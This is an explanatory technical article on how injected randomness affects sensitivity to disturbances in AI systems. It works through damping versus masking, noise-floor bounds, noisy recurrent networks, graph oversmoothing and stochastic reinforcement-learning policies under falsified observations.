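# Does injected randomness damp or amplify disturbances in AI systems?

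## How to tell whether noise damps or amplifies a disturbance

Many AI systems, such as chatbots, make random choices by design. A chatbot's language model reads the text so far, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, draws one at random, appends it and repeats. Someone who asks the same question twice may therefore get two different answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that even two identical copies of one model may get different questions right on the same benchmark, only because their random draws differ.

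Suppose a user mistypes one word and the answer changes. The typo may have caused the change, or the answer might have changed anyway because of the system's random draws. The typo is a disturbance (or perturbation), a change to a system's input or internal state whose later effect someone wants to follow. The random draws are injected noise, randomness that designers put into a system on purpose. Designers also inject noise into the hidden states of networks, the actions of software agents and the images they feed to a classifier (a program that assigns labels), often hoping to make the system less sensitive to disturbances.

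It is hard to tell whether noise damps a disturbance, because noise can look protective for three different reasons. It may damp the disturbance, so that the effect shrinks. It may mask the disturbance, so that the effect persists or even grows but is hidden by wide random variation. Or the testers may have failed to find the damaging disturbance, as happens with gradient masking, where a defence spoils the calculations that guide an attacker's search.

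### Where the noise sits and who chooses the disturbance

Designers can inject noise while they train a model, while the model is in use, or both. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) lists examples of each. During training, dropout switches off hidden units at random, and NEFTune adds noise to the vectors that represent the input words. During use, randomized smoothing adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to a classifier's raw input, and SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in a prompt to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Training noise affects the model's weights, and the finished model can run without noise. Noise added during use doesn't change the weights, but it makes each output depend on chance.

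A network trained without noise can fail badly when noise is added at test time. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), test-time noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 barely reduced an image classifier's accuracy and did not make it more robust, while a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced its accuracy to chance. In *Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018), networks trained without noise on images of handwritten digits did poorly under even low to medium noise, but training at the matching noise level kept the loss of accuracy below 0.3% for additive noise of strength up to 0.6. So when a robust system used noise in both training and testing, we can't attribute its robustness to the test-time noise without also testing the same weights with that noise off.

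The effect of a disturbance also depends on whether it is random or chosen by an attacker. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compares the smallest change that flips a classifier's label with the change needed in a random direction. For an input made of d numbers, the random change must be about √d times larger, provided the boundary between the labels does not curve too sharply. This is because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction that leads straight to the boundary, so nearly all of the change fails to bring the input closer to it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, the factor is roughly 390.

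An attacker who controls even a small share of a disturbance's dimensions can succeed with a much smaller disturbance than random noise would need. If the attacker can search freely within a randomly chosen subspace of m out of d dimensions, the disturbance needs to be only √(d/m) times the size of the worst-case one. With control over 1% of the dimensions, that factor is ten. Resistance to random disturbances is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist deliberate ones.

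### Three ways to compare two runs

In a same-noise comparison, the tester runs the system with and without the disturbance and gives both runs identical random draws. Any gap between them then comes from the disturbance. Probability theorists call this pairing synchronous coupling, one of several couplings listed in *Data-driven computation for periodic stochastic differential equations* (2025). In practice, the tester fixes the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used shared draws to compare different language models and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on benchmarks. Sharing the noise changed how the models' outputs were paired without changing the distribution of each model's outputs.

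Two runs with the same seed do not always get the same noise, however, because a generator produces its numbers in sequence. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. One extra infection in the disturbed run uses extra random numbers, so every later event gets a number that went to a different event in the undisturbed run. An AI agent that makes one extra random choice after a disturbance would shift its later numbers in the same way. To prevent this, the tester has to tie each random number to a particular event.

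In an independent-noise comparison, the two runs receive separate random draws, so the gap between them reflects both the disturbance and the noise. This is closer to ordinary use, where no two conversations with a chatbot share a seed. *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability* (Pham, Tabareau and Slotine, 2007) uses separate noises for that reason.

A distribution comparison measures how far the distribution of possible outputs with the disturbance differs from the distribution without it, instead of comparing outputs in pairs. The usual measure is the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A, such as "the label is cat" or "the output exceeds 3". It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the disturbance is equally likely to be present or absent,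 an observer who sees a single output can guess which correctly with probability at most (1 + distance)/2.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, use this distance to define robustness. A classifier is robust if no disturbance up to a given size can move its output distribution by more than a set amount. Such disturbances then can't raise its error rate by more than that amount. They also note that a classifier that outputs labels uniformly at random meets this definition perfectly but is useless.

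### A worked example

A one-line system is enough to make the comparisons disagree:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t)

Here x is the state, t is the step number, and w is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, drawn fresh at each step. The undisturbed run starts at 0 and the disturbed run at 1.

When both runs receive the same noise, subtracting one from the other cancels w completely. *Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise* (Koo, Lee and Shim, 2026) gives the continuous-time version of this cancellation. The gap is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so after ten steps it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. It would be the same with noise of any strength, including none, so the disturbance fades because of the 0.8 factor rather than the noise.

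With independent noise, each run's variance after ten steps is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … + 0.64⁹, or about 2.75. The difference between two runs has twice that variance, so its average size is about 1.9 even when there is no disturbance. A tester who saw the gap grow from 1 to 1.9 might well mistake the noise's effect for amplification of the disturbance.

For the distribution comparison, the possible outputs form two bell curves with standard deviation s = 1.66 and centres δ = 0.107 apart. The total variation distance between them is 2Φ(δ/(2s)) − 1, or 2.6%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Pinot and colleagues use the same formula for classifiers with Gaussian noise on the input.

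Now replace 0.8 with 1.1, so that the system enlarges whatever it holds.

| After ten steps | Factor 0.8 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same-noise gap | 0.11 | 2.6 |
| Average gap, independent noise | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Average gap, independent noise, no disturbance | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Total variation distance | 2.6% | 20% |

The same-noise gap has grown to 2.6 and will keep growing without limit. The total variation distance between the two output distributions is only 20%, so an observer of one output would correctly guess which distribution it came from just 60% of the time. That distance was 42% after the first step. It halved while the gap more than doubled because the system amplifies old noise along with the disturbance and adds new noise at every step. The noise masks the growing disturbance without damping it. Noise ten times as strong would reduce the distance to 2% but leave the gap unchanged.

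Masking offers some protection. An attacker who gets one try at the 1.1 system has little reliable influence over the single output that comes back, and the distribution comparison is the right measure of that influence. The drawback is that the output is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The same-noise gap is the right measure of whether the system recovers from errors.

Averaging separates the two cases. Let the operator run the 1.1 system 100 times and report the mean. The spread falls tenfold, to 0.52, while the centres stay 2.6 apart, and the total variation distance jumps from 20% to 99%. The masking has gone. With the factor 0.8 the averages still lie only 0.11 apart, because real damping survives averaging. (Classifiers are less simple than this linear system. A vote over many noisy copies of an input can itself respond less to a disturbance than the original classifier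 did, which is the idea behind randomized smoothing.)

### Growth rates

The standard measure of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, describe the largest one as the average exponential rate at which nearby network states diverge or converge. It is the long-run value of (1/t) ln(gap at time t / initial gap), for an infinitesimal initial gap. The gap grows if the exponent is positive and shrinks if it is negative. In the worked example, the exponent is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 in the damped case and ln 1.1 ≈ +0.10 in the amplified case.

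Noise that adds to the state drops out of both numbers, but noise that multiplies the state does not, and it can damp a disturbance. Koo and colleagues discuss a system whose state grows at a steady rate α while noise of strength β multiplies it. If α = 0.1, β = 1, and two runs start a distance of 1 apart under the same noise, the average gap after ten units of time is 2.7, the same as it would be without noise. The median gap, however, is only 0.018, and the noise lowers the Lyapunov exponent from +0.1 to −0.4. The disturbance dies out in most runs, but it grows very large in a few, and those few keep the average high. Whether the noise damps the disturbance therefore depends on whether one cares about the typical run or the rare bad one.

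The exponent also depends on whether the two trajectories being compared receive the same noise. Loreto, Paladin and Vulpiani, in *On the concept of complexity in random dynamical systems*, consider a particle jostled by noise in a landscape with two valleys. Two particles that start close together and receive the same noise converge, so the exponent is negative. If each receives its own noise, they eventually end up in different valleys. Loreto and colleagues conclude that the same system can count as regular when the noise is shared and chaotic when it is separate. They prefer to use separate noise, partly because nobody can extract the same-noise exponent from experimental data. That objection is weaker for AI systems, whose owners can usually fix the seed.

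### The noise floor

A single inequality describes how damping and noise combine when the two runs have separate noise. Let d(t) be the average gap between them at step t. Then

d(t+1) ≤ λ d(t) + ε

The contraction factor λ is the fraction of the gap that survives one step. The term ε is the fresh separation that each step can add. Applying the inequality twice gives d(2) ≤ λ² d(0) + ε(1 + λ), and applying it t times gives

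d(t) ≤ λᵗ d(0) + ε(1 + λ + … + λᵗ⁻¹) = λᵗ d(0) + ε(1 − λᵗ)/(1 − λ)

If λ is below 1, the powers of λ shrink to zero and the bound approaches ε/(1 − λ). This value is the noise floor, and it doesn't depend on the starting gap. If λ is 1 or more and ε is positive, the bound grows without limit.

The bound is standard. Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, notes that its geometric-series form appears in work on iterated random functions by Diaconis and Freedman, who trace it to earlier work. Pham and colleagues proved a continuous-time version for the mean squared gap between two runs with separate noises, and Pham (2008), in *Analysis of Discrete and Hybrid Stochastic Systems by Nonlinear Contraction Theory*, extended it to discrete-time systems. The bound has a floor because separate noises keep pushing the runs apart, however close they get. When both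 runs receive the same additive noise, ε is zero, so the floor is zero too.

The simple form of the bound can be loose. In the example with factor 0.8, two separate noise draws differ by 1.13 on average, so the bound puts the floor at 1.13/0.2, about 5.6, but the true long-run average gap is 1.9. The bound allows for every push widening the gap, when many pushes narrow it. The recursion is exact for squared gaps. Each step keeps 0.64 of the mean squared gap and adds 2, so the mean squared gap settles at 2/0.36, about 5.6, which gives a root-mean-square gap of 2.4.

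The same noisy system can seem to damp large disturbances and amplify small ones, because runs that start far apart converge until the distance between them reaches the floor, while runs that start very close together separate until they reach it. A positive ε also does not necessarily come from noise. Horváth fits λ and ε to text from language models and finds a positive ε even when each model always takes the most probable token, because the paired texts began from different prompts and stayed different.

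### Three questions for each case

Anyone who claims that noise protects a system or makes it unstable should be able to answer three questions about the evidence. Did the experimenters compare runs with the same noise, runs with independent noise, or output distributions? Was the disturbance random or chosen by an attacker, and did any attacker account for the noise? Did the experimenters judge single outputs or averages over many draws?

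## Noise in the hidden state of a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. A simple version updates the state like this:

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U x(t) + c)

Here h is the hidden state and x is the current item, such as a word, a pixel or an agent's observation of its surroundings. W, U and c contain the learned weights. Each number in h belongs to one unit, and the function tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. Designers can add a random draw to every unit at every step. This noise is called additive if its strength is fixed and state-dependent if its strength varies with h.

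A disturbance at an early step passes through the same matrix W at every later step, so even slight growth per step compounds. The injected noise also passes through W repeatedly, and *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) points out that this can amplify the noise.

### Additive noise in a saturating network

In the linear system of the previous section, additive noise cancelled out of the same-noise gap. In a network with tanh, the noise still does not enter the gap directly, but it affects the slope that multiplies the gap. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero, 0.42 at ±1 and 0.07 at ±2, where the unit is said to saturate. Noise that pushes units away from zero moves them to flatter parts of the curve, where a small difference in input changes the output less.

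The effect is easy to calculate for a large network with random weights. Let u be the number that a unit feeds into tanh, and draw the weights independently with mean 0 and variance g²/N, where N is the number of units. A small gap between two runs then obeys

mean squared gap at t+1 = g² × (mean squared slope) × mean squared gap at t

*Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016) uses the same product of g² and the mean squared slope to explain why fluctuations stabilize such networks. The variance v of u follows from v = g² × (mean of tanh² u) + σ², where σ is the strength of the noise. With g = 1.5 and no noise, v is 0.79, the mean squared slope is 0.51, and the gap between the two runs grows by about 7% per step. With σ = 1, v rises to 2.21, the mean squared slope falls to 0.33, and the gap shrinks by about 13% per step. After twenty steps, the gap is 3.7 times its original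 size without noise and 6% of its original size with noise. The two runs being compared receive the same noise, so the shrinking gap reflects real damping.

Engelken and colleagues simulated the continuous-time version with 1,000 tanh units, feeding each unit its own white noise and reusing the same draws in every run. Without input, large networks of this kind become chaotic once g exceeds 1. The largest Lyapunov exponent fell steadily as the noise grew stronger. With strong enough noise, the chaos disappeared and almost all starting states converged on the same trajectory.

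*Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* identifies a second way, besides saturation, that noise damps disturbances. Noise makes successive network states less alike, so the directions in which a disturbance grows keep changing and growth has less chance to build up. This can keep a network stable even when the slopes at each moment are steep enough to suggest growth.

Both effects require the noise to reach enough of the network. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) derives the critical share of units that must receive the input. Below that share, even very strong input can't suppress the chaos. The share depends only on how chaotic the network is without input. Correlated inputs also make chaos harder to suppress, at least in the networks studied in *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks*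 (2022), where recurrent inhibition offsets external excitation.

A negative exponent also describes only what happens to tiny gaps. Engelken and colleagues note that trained networks often have several stable patterns of activity. A large disturbance can push such a network from one pattern to another, and the network may never return to the first.

### When additive noise does the reverse

Noise can also move units to steeper parts of the curve. A unit resting at u = 2 has a squared slope of 0.005. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average squared slope to 0.10, because some draws move the unit back towards the steep middle. Adding noise may therefore make a network more sensitive if it was stable because its units were saturated.

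Oscillating systems can become chaotic in another way. In some of these systems, the state circles a stable loop and moves faster when it is further out. Without noise, the state returns to the loop after a push. Noise keeps knocking it off the loop, so two nearby states can end up at slightly different distances from the centre and circle at different speeds. This difference in speed, called shear, stretches the gap between them along the loop. If the shear is strong enough, the stretching outweighs the pull back to the loop.

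In *Shear-Induced Chaos*, Lin and Young (2007) found positive Lyapunov exponents in simulations of oscillators with shear under periodic kicks, random kicks and white noise. In *Positive Lyapunov Exponent in the Hopf Normal Form with Additive Noise*, Chemnitz and Engel (2022) proved that the exponent is positive under white noise for a standard oscillator with strong enough shear. Earlier work had shown that the exponent is negative when both noise and shear are small. The positive exponents rule out any general claim that additive noise stabilizes a nonlinear system, though neither study examined trained networks.

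### Why state-dependent noise can stabilize

State-dependent noise does enter the same-noise gap, because the two runs are in different states and so receive pushes of different sizes. The simplest case is the growing system with multiplicative noise from the previous section:

dx = a x dt + b x dW

Here x is the gap, a is its growth rate without noise, and b is the strength of the noise. The term dW is a random increment with mean 0 and variance dt. Each increment multiplies the gap's value at the start of the step.

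To find the typical growth rate, follow the logarithm of x. For a small relative change r = dx/x, the logarithm changes by r − r²/2. Here r = a dt + b dW, and r² averages b² dt, so

d(ln x) = (a − b²/2) dt + b dW

Over a long time, the random term grows far more slowly than the steady one, so the typical run grows at the rate a − b²/2. The b²/2 loss comes from compounding, just as a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original.

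In contrast, noise always makes the mean square grow faster. Since d(x²) = 2x dx + (dx)², the average of x² grows at the rate 2a + b².

When a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the typical growth rate is 0.5 − 1.125 = −0.625, while the mean square grows at a rate of 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. After ten units of time, a gap that started at 1 has a median of 0.002 and a mean of 148. About 9% of runs have a larger gap than at the start, and the largest of these gaps account for nearly all of the mean. By time 100, only about 15 runs in a million have a larger gap than at the start, yet the mean has kept growing.

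*Neural SDE* (2019) used an example of this kind to argue for adding noise to neural networks. The paper gives the typical rate as 1 − σ², which appears to omit a factor of one half on the σ² term. With that factor included, the noise must exceed √2, rather than 1, to stabilize the example. The paper's simulation used 2.8, which is above both thresholds.

The result is harder to carry over to a network, where the gap is a vector with d entries. Suppose the noise pushes the gap independently in every direction, with a strength proportional to the gap's length. The push along the gap contributes −b²/2 to the typical growth rate, as before. Each of the d − 1 sideways pushes contributes +b²/2, because a step at right angles to a line always ends further from the line's starting point. The total is

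a + (d − 2) b²/2

This noise stabilizes a one-dimensional system, doesn't change the rate in two dimensions, and destabilizes systems with three or more. With 128 units, the rate is a + 63b². Noise that multiplies the whole gap by one shared random factor has no component perpendicular to the gap, so the rate is still a − b²/2 in any number of dimensions.

This matters for a theorem in Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, which bounds the same-noise Lyapunov exponent Λ. Suppose the noise acting on the gap always has a total size between p and q times the gap. The theorem then gives

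Λ ≤ −p² + q²/2 + (largest growth rate without noise)

The last term is an upper bound, computed from the weights and the steepest slope of the response curve. If p = q = b, the noise contributes −b²/2, as in the one-dimensional case. If the noise is additive, p and q are both zero and it contributes nothing. The theorem, which appears to show that noise can stabilize an unstable network of any size, needs an extra condition on the direction of the noise. Its proof requires the noise to act along the gap, and the condition on the noise's total size guarantees that only in one dimension. Independent noise in every direction meets the size condition but makes a network of three or more units less stable.

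### What training with noise does to the weights

Lim and colleagues inject noise only during training, so the noise cannot stabilize the trained network while it runs. The benefit must come from the weights, and they explain how noise changes them in another theorem.

Suppose a little noise enters at step m. By the last step, the network has multiplied its effect by some factor Φ(m), the product of the growth factors along the way. A small shift in the final state changes the loss (the error score that training minimizes) by a term proportional to the shift and a term proportional to its square. The first averages to zero over the noise, and the second does not. For a single unit, with noise of overall strength ε, this gives approximately

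average loss with noise = loss without noise + (ε²/2) × curvature × Σ δ (Φ(m) s(m))²

Here δ is the step size, s(m) is the relative strength of the noise at step m, and the curvature is that of the loss at the final state. The full formula has another term, which can be positive or negative and becomes negligible when the steps are short.

Training on the noisy loss therefore penalizes weights that carry disturbances forward. The penalty can be large for long sequences. Over 783 steps, a growth factor of 1.01 per step multiplies a disturbance by about 2,400, while a factor of 0.99 shrinks it to about 0.0004 of its original size. Lim and colleagues also proved that smaller values of Φ raise a lower bound on how much an input must change before the network labels it differently.

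The penalty covers only the directions in which the noise pushes, so designers have a reason to shape the noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) explores this idea outside recurrent networks. It describes earlier work in which noise modelled on rotations of some images made a network more robust to rotations of other images.

Lim and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with each digit read as a sequence of 784 pixels. Each network had 128 units, and the results are averages over ten training seeds. The Lipschitz RNN is the same design trained without noise, so it serves as the baseline. The noisy versions combined state-dependent noise of strength 0.02 with additive noise of strength 0.02 or 0.05.

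| Accuracy on digits | No training noise | Additive noise 0.02 | Additive noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| White noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 47.1% | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| Random black or white, 10% of pixels | 73.5% | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| Gradient attack, size 0.1 | 58.9% | 79.6% | 86.8% |
| Gradient attack, size 0.15 | 37.1% | 58.3% | 70.6% |

The gains were smaller on heartbeat recordings. Both networks scored 97.7% on clean recordings. With white noise of standard deviation 1.2, accuracy fell to 88.9% for the ordinary network and 92.6% for the noise-trained one.

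The attack in the table is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how the loss changes with each input number and moves every number by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Because the attack is deliberate, these results are more informative than tests with random corruption. The trained network runs without noise, so randomness can't have spoiled the attacker's gradients. But FGSM takes only one step, and an attacker who takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, usually does more damage. The figures show that the trained weights are less sensitive, but not how the network would fare against a strong attack.

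Ma, Yan and Tang (2023), in *Exploiting Noise as a Resource for Computation and Learning*, kept the noise on during use. The units in their networks communicate by spikes, and noise in each unit's voltage makes its firing random. In a test on event-camera recordings, they disturbed the spikes inside the network. The noisy network's accuracy was 4.5% higher than its deterministic counterpart's at disturbance level 0.01, and 46.3% higher at level 0.04. The noisy networks also did better against two adversarial attacks, FGSM and an optimization-based one. Because these networks were also trained with noise, the noise during use may account for only part of the improvement.

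If damping makes every difference between states fade quickly, a recurrent network also loses its memory, because it stores information about earlier inputs in those differences. Lim and colleagues warn that very small values of Φ can hinder learning and that noise could harm long-term memory. The trade-off between damping and memory is explicit in *Variational Adaptive Noise and Dropout towards Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), which adds noise to the state and pulls the state's distribution towards one computed from the latest input alone. A state that matched this target exactly would carry neither disturbances nor memory from earlier steps.

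### A classifier whose noise fades

In *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2024) built a network designed to discard the details of its input. The pixels of an image set the starting state, and the network then runs with no further input. The researchers gave it one resting state, or attractor, for each label. Training shapes the regions around the attractors so that images of a 3, for example, all end at the attractor for 3.

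In the stochastic version, each unit receives independent noise of strength

σ × tanh[(D₁ × D₂ × … × D_K)^(1/K)]

where D_k is the squared distance to attractor k divided by the number of units, and K is the number of labels. If the state reaches any attractor, one of the distances is zero and the noise stops. In repeated runs from one image, the states first spread apart and then came together again as the noise faded. The noise leaves no lasting floor under the gap because it doesn't keep renewing itself.

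On clean MNIST digits, the deterministic model scored 97.2%. The stochastic models scored 98.0% at σ = 0.1, 97.8% at 0.5 and 97.2% at 1.0. On a simpler task with three letters, every model scored 99.8% or 99.9%. The noise therefore reduced accuracy on clean images very little, if at all.

Chicchi and colleagues then corrupted the images, either by replacing a share p of the pixels with random values or by adding a random number between −p and p to every pixel. All the models lost accuracy as p rose, but the stochastic ones lost less, and those with the most noise lost the least. Training stopped converging properly when σ exceeded 0.2 for the letters or 1.0 for the digits.

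The paper calls these corruptions "random adversarial attacks", but they were not chosen to cause an error. By the √d rule from the previous section, a random change to a 784-pixel image must be about 28 times larger than the best-chosen one to flip the label. A model could therefore resist every random corruption in these tests and still fail under a much smaller optimized change. Testing for this would require an attack that uses gradients through the whole run, averaged over the noise. The experiments also trained and ran each model at the same σ, so they don't separate the effect of noise during training from its effect when the model runs.

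### When damping is the problem

Graph neural networks process data about linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Each item, or node, has a list of features, and at every step the network blends these with the features of the node's neighbours. After many steps, all the nodes can end up with nearly the same features, a failure called oversmoothing. Oversmoothing shrinks the differences between nodes within one run, which the network uses to tell them apart.

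Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Persistent Gaussian Perturbations Prevent Oversmoothing in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ to every feature after every step. Let S be the long-run average of the nodes' total squared distance from their mean. For N nodes with d features each,

S = (what remains of S after one update) + σ²(N − 1)d

The remainder can't be negative, so S is at least σ²(N − 1)d and the nodes never become identical. The paper states a higher minimum, σ²(N − 1)d/(1 − α²), where α is the contraction factor of the update. But the inequality in its proof makes that value a maximum. For 100 nodes with 16 features, α = 0.95 and σ = 0.1, S therefore lies between 15.8 and 162.

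In the simulations, noise prevented the collapse. The differences between linked nodes decayed towards zero without noise but settled above zero at every positive noise level. In a nonlinear graph network, the average squared difference grew almost exactly in proportion to σ².

However, these remaining differences between nodes come from the random draws, not from the initial features. Another theorem in the paper shows that the distribution of node differences converges to the same limit from every starting point. If two runs start with different features but receive the same noise, the gap between their node differences shrinks to at most α times its previous size at each step. With α = 0.95, at most three millionths of the gap is left after 250 steps, so the input is lost as completely as it would be without noise. Haghir Chehreghani did not measure accuracy on any task, but a classifier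 that read these final states would receive almost nothing but noise.

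## Deterministic and stochastic policies with memory

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. At each step, the policy turns an observation into an action, which changes the agent's surroundings and so the next observation. A disturbance can travel round this loop. If a walking robot misjudges the angle of its torso and steps a little differently, all its later observations differ too. The digit classifiers in the previous section had no such loop, because a classifier's output doesn't change the pixels it receives. Even if an agent's network damps a disturbance, the body it controls may amplify it.

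Many agents see only part of what matters, which is called partial observation. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent crosses a 10-by-10 maze but sees only the nine squares around it. A recurrent policy makes up for this by keeping information from earlier observations in its hidden state, so each action depends on both that information and the current observation.

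A deterministic policy always takes the same action for the same observation and hidden state. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to every action and draws one according to those probabilities. Noise in the hidden state instead alters the agent's memory, and can persist even when the current action stays the same. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action. Part of that model's internal, or latent, state may be drawn at random, which changes the agent's predictions and therefore its actions.

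### How a random action passes on a disturbance

If a disturbance lowers the probability of turning left from 51% to 49%, a deterministic policy that takes the likelier action switches to turning right. A stochastic policy that receives the same random draw with and without the disturbance changes its action only 2% of the time. If the probability falls from 90% to 88% instead, the deterministic policy still turns left, while the stochastic one again changes its action 2% of the time. For probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, both policies would change about 2% of their actions, but the stochastic policy's changes would be spread more evenly over situations.

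Over 100 such steps, the stochastic policy has an 87% chance of at least one changed action. The outcome then depends on whether the environment brings the two runs back together. With separate random draws and a 51% chance of choosing one of the two actions, even undisturbed runs would differ in about half their actions, which would hide most of the disturbance's effect.

### An attacker who falsifies observations

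*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a state-adversarial decision process. The attacker knows the policy and can replace each observation with a false one, but this doesn't change the agent's true state, and rewards and state transitions still depend on the true state.

The example has three states arranged in a circle and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving out of state 1 earns one point, as does staying in state 2 or state 3. All other state-action pairs earn nothing. A point k steps in the future counts for 0.99ᵏ, so earning a point at every step gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

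Without an attacker, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two, and it has a value of 100 from any starting state. The attacker can reduce this to zero by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, so that it stays, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3, so that it moves. A policy that flips a fair coin has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because it earns a point half the time whatever state it is shown.

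The table gives the value of several policies under attack. The last two rows are additions to the example in the paper.

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 90% | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
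| Stay; if the first step pays nothing, move once, then stay | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The example proves that there can be a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy matches from every start. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well from every start. But the theorem does not show that stochastic policies are better in general, since "always stay" averages 66.7 over the three starts and the coin averages 50.

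The coin is safe because it ignores the falsified observation, but it gives up half of the reward available without an attacker. "Always stay" is equally immune and involves no randomness, but it gets stuck in state 1, which randomness provides a way to leave.

Memory can replace randomness here. The policy in the last row is deterministic and only needs to remember whether its first step earned a reward. It works if the agent can see its rewards and the attacker can't falsify them. The theorem covers only policies that choose actions based on the current observation alone, so it doesn't show that an agent with memory needs random actions.

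Randomness can substitute for memory even without an attacker. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that random actions keep a memoryless agent from staying in a hall forever, and discusses policies with internal state as another approach. In a three-state task from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the agent always sees the same thing, and the best fixed memoryless policy picks one of the two actions with probability about 0.39. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) argues that stochastic policies are also harder to exploit, but its proofs concern changes in the reward, not disturbed observations.

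For less extreme policies, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss that the attacker can cause:

loss ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R × D

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the largest reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities for a true observation and a falsified one. In the example, γ = 0.99 and R = 1, so the bound is 19,802 × D. The loss can't exceed 100 in this case, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.5%.

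A policy with Gaussian actions can lower D by making its average action respond less to the observation, which is damping, or by widening its noise, which is masking. Zhang and colleagues used the bound to design a training penalty on changes in the action. The penalty made agents more robust to strong white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights. The gains appeared in PPO, which draws its actions at random, and also in DDPG and DQN, which learn deterministic policies, so the improvement did not require random actions.

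### One kick to the hidden state

Li and colleagues tested how agents respond to disturbances in their memory. They trained three kinds of recurrent network on mazes and on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. An agent attempted the same maze or level several times and kept its hidden state between attempts, so it could use what it had learned. After a few attempts, its behaviour became repetitive and its hidden state began to trace a closed loop.

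The researchers recorded an undisturbed run at this stage. Then, without changing the weights, they added Gaussian noise to the whole hidden state at a single step and tracked it afterwards. They repeated this with several random draws. In the mazes and many of the games, the hidden state briefly left its loop and then returned.

The exceptions were Bossfight and Bigfish, where the hidden state made long excursions before it came near a stable pattern, although some levels showed partial recovery. Li and colleagues attribute the excursions to the moving enemies, projectiles and fish, which keep changing what the agent sees and force it to react moment by moment.

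They also estimated Lyapunov exponents over 1,000 steps and found them mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones. Their theory explains the return to the loop by a gap that shrinks with each cycle. If the observations repeat every T steps and the network multiplies any gap by λ < 1 at each step, a full cycle multiplies it by λᵀ. With λ = 0.99 and T = 50, 61% of the gap remains after one cycle and less than 1% after ten.

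That argument depends on both runs continuing to receive the same repeating observations. This is likely in a maze, because a small change in the hidden state doesn't affect the agent's position unless it changes an action. In Bossfight, one changed action can alter the rest of the fight. The damping therefore depends partly on the task.

The kick was also random, so the return to the loop is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a kick whose direction an attacker chose. Another experiment in the same paper shows how much direction matters. When the researchers randomized all hidden-state directions except those most closely tied to behaviour, the agent still took the best route at once, typically in about 50 steps. It had to explore again, and typically needed about 250 steps, when they randomized only those directions.

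### Chaos in control policies

Deterministic policies can also make a stable system chaotic. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained agents on simulated control tasks using SAC, which learns with random actions; TD3, which learns a deterministic policy; and Dreamer V3, which uses a recurrent world model. The simulated physics contained no randomness. Young and Pugeault disturbed the starting state by 0.0001 and estimated the Lyapunov exponents over 1,000 steps.

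When the agent took no action, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero in every task. Under SAC and TD3, it was negative in simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, so disturbances died out. In the tasks with a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah", it was positive under SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even in the pole-balancing task. SAC's policies were chaotic in the harder tasks even though they had learned with random actions.

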